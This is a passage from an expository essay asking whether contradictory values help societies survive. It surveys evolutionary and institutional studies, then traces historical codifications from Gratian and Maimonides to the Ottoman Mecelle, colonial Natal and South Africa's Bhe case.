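The advantage depends on rebalancing the two groups in each generation. If children always copied their parents, the 50 welcoming families would become 100 and then 40, the 50 wary families would become 20 and then 40, and the total would again be 80. So some children in each generation must reject their parents' values. In 1982, the information scientist William Cooper and the biologist Robert Kaplan called a similar strategy in animals "adaptive coin-flipping". However, every family in the example holds one clear value, so none needs to contradict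 itself.

Other models involve individuals that appear inconsistent. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal that gathers food as fast as possible can have circular preferences, and can change its choice between two foods when a third appears. This happens because the foods on offer now carry information about what will be available soon. For example, a riskier option may be worth trying if a good fallback is likely to remain nearby. An observer who records only the animal's choices will see an inconsistency, but the animal has one stable aim and responds sensibly to its situation. The model is a reason to be careful about calling people irrational, but it doesn't show that real contradictions are useful.

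### When a benefit explains a practice

Even if contradictory values benefit a society, that may not be why it has them. The philosopher Jon Elster made this objection to many explanations in the social sciences. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he argued that an unintended and unrecognised benefit to a group can explain a practice only if the practice produces the benefit and the benefit helps to keep the practice going. Social scientists often established the first condition and assumed the second.

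Some of the cases in this section can be explained without a hidden benefit. The members of the sentencing commission deliberately avoided a dispute about principles. In other cases, a practice persists because it benefits particular people. The Kachin aristocrat gained a title and avoided his dues, and lords gain from the confusion about who is boble. These mechanisms would keep a contradiction going whether it helped or harmed the rest of society.

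Competition between societies could spread contradictory values if those values helped groups survive and other groups copied the survivors or lost land to them. In a 1995 study of New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined how fast this could happen. They found that between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups died out in each generation. They estimated that, at those rates, a single beneficial custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region. That is fast enough to shape some long-standing traditions, but too slow to explain values that have changed within a century.

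Lasting societies are full of contradictions, but this is weak evidence that contradictions help societies last. Suppose 100 societies have contradictory values and ten have consistent ones, and a tenth of each kind survives. Ten of the 11 survivors will have contradictory values, even though those values made no difference to their survival. Lasting may also cause contradictions, because a society that survives for centuries has time to accumulate rules and ideals from many periods.

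### Measuring survival

Researchers have measured how long political systems and communities last, but they studied institutions and rules rather than personal values. The most relevant study is *Institutional Inconsistency and Political Instability* (2006), by Scott Gates, Håvard Hegre and colleagues, which covers 1800 to 2000. They classified political systems by how each chose its leaders, how far it limited their power, and how many people could take part in politics. Systems that were democratic in all three respects, or autocratic in all three, lasted longer than mixed ones. Dictatorships that allowed wide participation were the least stable.

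This counts against the idea that contradictions in general help a political system survive. It also fits Leach's description of gumsa, which was a compromise between two ideals and kept changing into something else. But a country's constitution can be consistent while its citizens disagree widely, and democracy may last partly because it allows this. Some mixed systems may also have been already changing when the researchers classified them, in which case the mixture was a symptom of instability.

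Evidence from written constitutions also challenges the view that vague agreements last best. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were more detailed, easier to amend, and written with wider participation. Detail may help because it forces people to settle disputes early, or because groups that have bargained over a document have more reason to defend it. The advantage of easy amendment suggests that room to change matters, but people can provide that room openly through an amendment procedure, without contradictory rules.

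Smaller communities are easier to compare because there are many of them and most fail. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). Religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. Among the religious communes, those that demanded more sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol or private property, lasted longer. These demands had no such effect in secular communes. The study measured how strict the rules were, but strict rules aren't necessarily consistent.

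A better test would begin with a complete list of similar new groups, such as cooperatives or religious communities, so that it included groups that later failed. Researchers would ask members early on which general principles they accepted and how they judged particular cases. They could use the answers to calculate how often each member contradicted himself and, separately, how much the members differed from each other. They would then follow the groups for decades and compare how long those of similar size and wealth lasted.

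The most informative comparison would be between groups whose members each have consistent values but disagree with one another, and groups whose members all share the same contradictory values. If the first kind survived just as well, disagreement between members would be enough, and people could make their own values consistent without endangering the group. If the second kind did better, contradictions within individuals would help the group in a way that disagreement doesn't. Some of the groups would also have to face a serious change in their circumstances, such as a war or the loss of their main income, because any protection from mixed values would show only when conditions change.

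## What happened when societies put their norms into a single code?

A study like that would take decades, but the history of codification, which replaces scattered or disputed norms with one authoritative written set, provides rougher evidence. People who draw up a code look for conflicting norms and then choose between them or reconcile them, much as a person does when she makes her values consistent. The evidence is more relevant to consistency than to systematicity, because judges need one answer to each question but can manage with thousands of separate rules.

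### Two ways to reconcile the same texts

By the twelfth century, the law of the western Church consisted of rulings by popes, councils and early Christian writers, many of which conflicted. Around 1140 Gratian, a teacher in Bologna, collected them in a textbook called *Concordia discordantium canonum*, or "Harmony from Discordant Canons". Winroth explains in *Gratian, Concordia discordantium canonum* that Gratian used the title to announce his aim of reconciling the contradictions. According to CanonLaw.info, the book covers more than 4,000 provisions, and the Church never officially recognised it.

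Gratian usually tried to keep all his authorities. According to *Gratian, Decretum of (Concordia Discordantium Canonum)*, he argued that most conflicts were only apparent and often arose because people understood the same term differently. Theologians in northern France had pioneered this way of reconciling texts, and Wei (2016) notes in *Gratian and the School of Laon* that Gratian knew many of the doctrines they debated.

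In one of Gratian's cases, a woman leaves her betrothed and marries someone else. The first man demands her back, so Gratian has to decide whether the betrothal had already made them husband and wife. Pope Nicholas I had written in 866 that a couple's consent is enough for a marriage. A text that Gratian attributed to Augustine said that there is no marriage without sexual union. Other texts allowed a betrothed woman to enter a convent without asking her fiancé, although a wife needed her husband's agreement.

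Gratian answered that betrothal begins a marriage and intercourse completes it. On this reading, Nicholas was right about how a marriage begins and Augustine about how it is completed, and a betrothed woman could enter a convent because her marriage was still incomplete. Gratian could therefore keep every text. But Nicholas hadn't written that consent only begins a marriage, so Gratian kept Nicholas's words by changing what they implied.

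In Paris, Peter Lombard reconciled the authorities with a different distinction. He separated a promise to marry in the future from consent to be married now, and thought that present consent made a complete marriage. A couple who had exchanged present consent but never slept together were therefore fully married for Lombard but not for Gratian. Later in the century, Pope Alexander III mostly sided with Lombard, but he kept part of Gratian's view by letting either spouse leave an unconsummated marriage to enter a religious order. Both schools had wanted to reconcile the same texts, but that aim didn't determine which distinction to draw.

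### A code without the arguments

Gratian left the conflicting texts in his book, so a reader who disliked his solution could look for another. Jewish scholars disagreed about whether a code should preserve conflicting opinions. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, records many rejected opinions and explains that a later court may want to rely on one of them. The Talmud, which comments on the Mishnah, reports that the school of Shammai lit eight lamps on the first night of Hanukkah and one fewer each night. The school of Hillel started with one and added one each night because, according to the Talmud, people should increase in holy matters and not decrease. Jews follow Hillel, but the Talmud elsewhere calls the teachings of both schools the words of the living God.

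Maimonides, a philosopher and physician in Egypt, left nearly all such disputes out of his code, the *Mishneh Torah*, which he completed around 1180. He wanted people to be able to learn the whole law from the Bible and this one work. In the laws of Hanukkah, he says to light one more lamp each night and doesn't mention Shammai. The practice didn't change, but someone who learned it only from Maimonides wouldn't know there had been an alternative or why Hillel's school had rejected it.

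Abraham ben David, a scholar in Provence, objected that Maimonides had omitted his sources and proofs. A judge who had learned a different rule from his own teachers couldn't tell whether Maimonides had a better argument or had merely preferred another authority. Later scholars spent centuries tracing his sources and disputing his conclusions, and publishers printed their commentaries around his text. The same thing happened to Joseph Caro's *Shulchan Aruch* (1565), another attempt at a single guide. Moses Isserles of Kraków soon added notes wherever the customs of central and eastern European Jews differed, and these became part of the standard edition.

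### The Ottoman civil code

For most of its history, Islamic law also preserved rival opinions. Shaham, a scholar of Islamic law, calls it a "jurists' law" because independent experts created it, rather than a national legislature. Sunni jurists belonged to four main schools, and from 1265 Cairo had a chief judge from each. The choice of judge could matter a great deal to a woman whose husband had disappeared. She could ask a Maliki judge to end the marriage after four years, but Hanafi jurists generally presumed him alive until other men of his age had died.

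The Ottoman Empire adopted the Hanafi school, but Hanafi jurists disagreed among themselves. *Majalla al-Ahkam al-Adliyya*, a history of the Ottoman code, reports that judges sometimes had trouble choosing the right opinion, and that the growth of trade after the Industrial Revolution required new rules. Some officials wanted to adapt the French civil code. The statesman Ahmed Cevdet Pasha preferred to build a code from Hanafi law and led the commission that produced the Mecelle between 1869 and 1876.

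The drafters often resolved a conflict by picking one of the existing opinions. Suppose a merchant orders a ship, and the builder makes it exactly as described. Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, would let the merchant change his mind when he saw it, but his student Abu Yusuf would hold the merchant to the contract. The drafters chose Abu Yusuf's rule because factories were now making guns and steamships to order. The code also barred judges from following another jurist's opinion on a question once the sultan had ordered them to follow a particular one.

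The code was consistent but not very systematic. It had 1,851 articles, according to the Swiss university EPFL. Ninety-nine of these were general maxims, such as the rule that harm must be removed, but the drafters warned judges not to decide cases from the maxims alone.

Historians disagree about how sharply codification broke with earlier practice. In *The Mecelle* (2013), Ayoub argues that the code's supporters justified codification mainly by appealing to forms of legal writing that Hanafi jurists already used. *Beyond the Sharia and Codified Law Dichotomy*, Aydin's review of a later book by Ayoub, describes how scholars and the state had been reshaping Hanafi law together since the sixteenth century. *Forms and institutions of justice* discusses work by the historian Burak, who also finds that a uniform Ottoman canon of legal books emerged well before the Mecelle. So the range of acceptable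 opinions was probably already narrowing before the code was written.

Others think codification made Islamic law a different kind of law, even where the rules stayed the same. Rudolph Peters described the change in the title of a 2002 article, *From jurists' law to statute law*. Wael Hallaq argues in *Sharīʿa* (2009) that the state took over the authority to decide what the law was, and that judges who had reasoned from a large body of scholarly opinion now applied an official text. On this view, the merchant loses both his right to reject the ship and the chance of finding a judge who thinks Abu Hanifa had the better argument.

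Later events support Hallaq's point about authority. Once the government decided what the law was, it could also replace the law's source. In 1917 the Ottoman government issued a family law that borrowed from other schools, partly to help wives whose husbands had disappeared. This gave women under Hanafi law a remedy that other women had once obtained by choosing their judge. In 1926 the new Turkish republic replaced the Mecelle with a code adapted from Switzerland's.

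### Centuries of tolerated disagreement

The Arabist Thomas Bauer thinks Muslim societies lost something larger, a willingness to accept several meanings or rules as equally valid. In *A Culture of Ambiguity*, first published in German in 2011, he argues that this willingness was unusually strong before the colonial period. Hagen's 2021 review of the English translation, also titled *A Culture of Ambiguity*, summarises his main examples. Early Muslims recited the Qur'an in a growing number of versions. Scholars settled on a standard text but still accepted seven or ten ways of reading it, and the fifteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Jazari thought this variety enriched its meaning. Modernists and Salafis, who disagree about much else, have both looked for one correct reading. The University of Münster's *The Culture of Ambiguity* adds that Bauer regards Islamism as a new and intolerant ideology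 rather than a return to an older Islam.

Bauer blames the change on Western colonialism. Hagen objects that Bauer's history more or less stops in the early sixteenth century and leaves out the Ottoman period, when religious boundaries hardened long before colonial rule. Bauer also says little about theologians and philosophers who insisted on a single truth. His evidence therefore shows that people in some fields lived with disagreement for centuries more convincingly than it explains why they stopped.

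That tolerance needn't have involved contradiction. Hagen explains that in Bauer's account jurists dealt in probabilities, whereas theologians insisted on one truth. A jurist could let both his own opinion and a rival's stand without contradicting himself, as long as he wasn't certain of both, because he could think that his own was probably right and that the rival's might be.

### Who inherits from a twin

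In colonial Africa, norms were often written down by people who did not live by them. In 1878, officials in the British colony of Natal issued a Code of Native Law, which mainly covered marriage and inheritance. McClendon's *A Dangerous Doctrine* describes a 1929 case in which the code overrode what local people regarded as their custom.

Nyovana Mazibuko had worked in Johannesburg and sent money home to his twin brother, Kula, to buy cattle. Nyovana died without an heir, leaving 38 cattle and 18 goats. Under the code, they would go to the eldest brother, Dhlozi. Kula argued that twins were one person, so the property was still his. Dhlozi himself had arranged for Kula's clothes to be buried with Nyovana and had given Nyovana's clothes to Kula. The local chief ruled for Kula, and every witness except Dhlozi supported him.

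Two colonial courts reversed the decision. Kula and the chief had both mentioned that people used to kill one of each pair of twins, so the custom of inheriting from a twin had to be fairly new. The judges held that a custom of 50 or 60 years couldn't override the eldest son's rights, which they believed had existed since "time immemorial". But the chief traced part of the rule to Theophilus Shepstone, a colonial official, who had ruled that all the property in a homestead belonged to its head.

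Consistency didn't require this outcome. "The eldest brother inherits, except from a twin" is a consistent rule, and people make exceptions like this as their circumstances change. The judges rejected the exception because they thought real African custom didn't change.

In *Law, Custom and Social Order*, Chanock (1985) examined how Africans and British officials shaped customary law in what are now Malawi and Zambia. Shadle (1999) explains in *Changing Traditions to Meet Current Altering Conditions* that Chanock found officials heard contradictory accounts of custom, picked out what they took to be the basic rules, and applied them strictly. Officials did this decades before they were ready to write a formal code. Many historians add that the officials relied on elders, whose accounts of custom favoured older men over women and the young.

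Kenya is a useful comparison because most officials there opposed codification. Shadle reports that they expected a code to "crystallise" custom and limit their ability to steer social change, and that they wanted to keep professional judges out of African disputes. Elders who helped write down customary law still decided cases more flexibly than their written versions allowed. British rule alone therefore doesn't explain the rigidity in Natal. But the lack of a code may not explain Kenya's flexibility either, since few disputes between Africans there reached a British official. Kula would have kept the cattle if his case had ended with the chief, whether or not there was a code.

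*Neo-Traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003) argues that colonial governments had less power to invent traditions than historians have claimed, because chiefs needed their communities' support and people kept reinterpreting the past for themselves.

### Official and living custom

The rule that had defeated Kula came before the Constitutional Court of South Africa in *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004). Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter in Cape Town, had died without a will. His two young daughters and their mother, Nontupheko Bhe, had depended on him, and the family's home was a temporary shelter on a plot he had bought. Under a 1927 law that applied only to Africans, a magistrate made Mgolombane's father the sole heir. The father lived in another province and planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

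The court explained that under the old rule preferring male heirs, an heir took charge of the family's property but had to support everyone who depended on it. By 2004 many heirs took the property without supporting the dependants, while other families had changed the custom so that widows often kept their husbands' land. Statutes, textbooks and earlier judgments had preserved the old rule but not the way of life that went with it. The court called this official version "a poor reflection, if not a distortion of the true customary law".

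The judges struck down the 1927 provisions and the rule that only men could inherit, then had to decide what should replace them. They considered using living custom, meaning the rules people actually followed, but had too little evidence of what it was. Developing it case by case would be slow, and similar families might get different answers. So they applied the general inheritance statute to everyone until Parliament acted, with changes for men who left more than one wife. They also let families agree on a different division if nobody took advantage of the weaker members.

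So the court, which had blamed written rules for freezing custom, replaced them with another written rule. Justice Ngcobo dissented in part and wanted to develop the customary rule to fit the constitution. Van Niekerk, a South African law professor, argues that abolishing such a central rule will be a theoretical exercise and will widen the gap between official law and what people do. *Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha* (Himonga, 2017) finds major areas of agreement between Ngcobo's judgment and recent research on living custom. Still, the majority had a strong reason for its choice. Two girls of ten and three couldn't negotiate with their grandfather, and a flexible custom protects people only if someone with power is willing to adapt it for them.

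### The case for codes

Jeremy Bentham, who coined the word "codification", complained that English judges made law the way a man trains a dog, by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. A published code lets people obey a rule, or object to it, before anyone punishes them. Codes can also restrain those in power. McClendon notes that Natal adopted its code partly to limit the power of Shepstone, who had been running the system rather autocratically.

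A code doesn't have to stop norms from changing, either. An article of the French civil code of 1804 made people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. Its drafters meant it mainly as an introduction to the rules on animals and buildings. In 1896 France's highest court used it against the owner of a tugboat whose boiler had exploded, and in 1930 it applied the article to a lorry that had injured a girl. The victim's side did not have to prove in either case that the owner had been careless. Judges had drawn a rule the drafters never intended from wording that had not changed since 1804.

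### What else was changing

It is hard to tell how much of the change in these cases came from the effort to be consistent. The Ottoman commission was also responding to foreign trade and to rivals who wanted a French code. Officials in Natal governed a conquered population, and by the 1920s they hoped that stronger chiefs and fathers would keep young people from leaving for the towns or joining radical movements. Giving property to the eldest male suited that policy, so officials might have favoured that rule even if African customs had never conflicted.

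Maimonides's code has fewer of these complications, because no government imposed it. He mostly followed the Talmud's own methods for deciding disputes, so many of his verdicts were already standard. His larger change was to leave out the rejected opinions and the reasons. Gratian, who also had no power to legislate, kept both but still had to introduce a new distinction. These two cases suggest that making norms consistent can change the reasons people have for them, or what they imply, even without conquest or an official's interests. But both men were interpreting texts they regarded as authoritative, which limited how many rules they could openly discard.

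Legal rules are also only part of what people value. The colonial courts could give the cattle to Dhlozi, but they couldn't make Kula believe that he and his brother had been two people. Families in South Africa could go on following customs that magistrates ignored. Someone who revises her own convictions to fit a system doesn't keep the old ones, so in that respect she may lose more than a society does when it adopts a code. But unlike Kula, she can stop when a change seems wrong to her.
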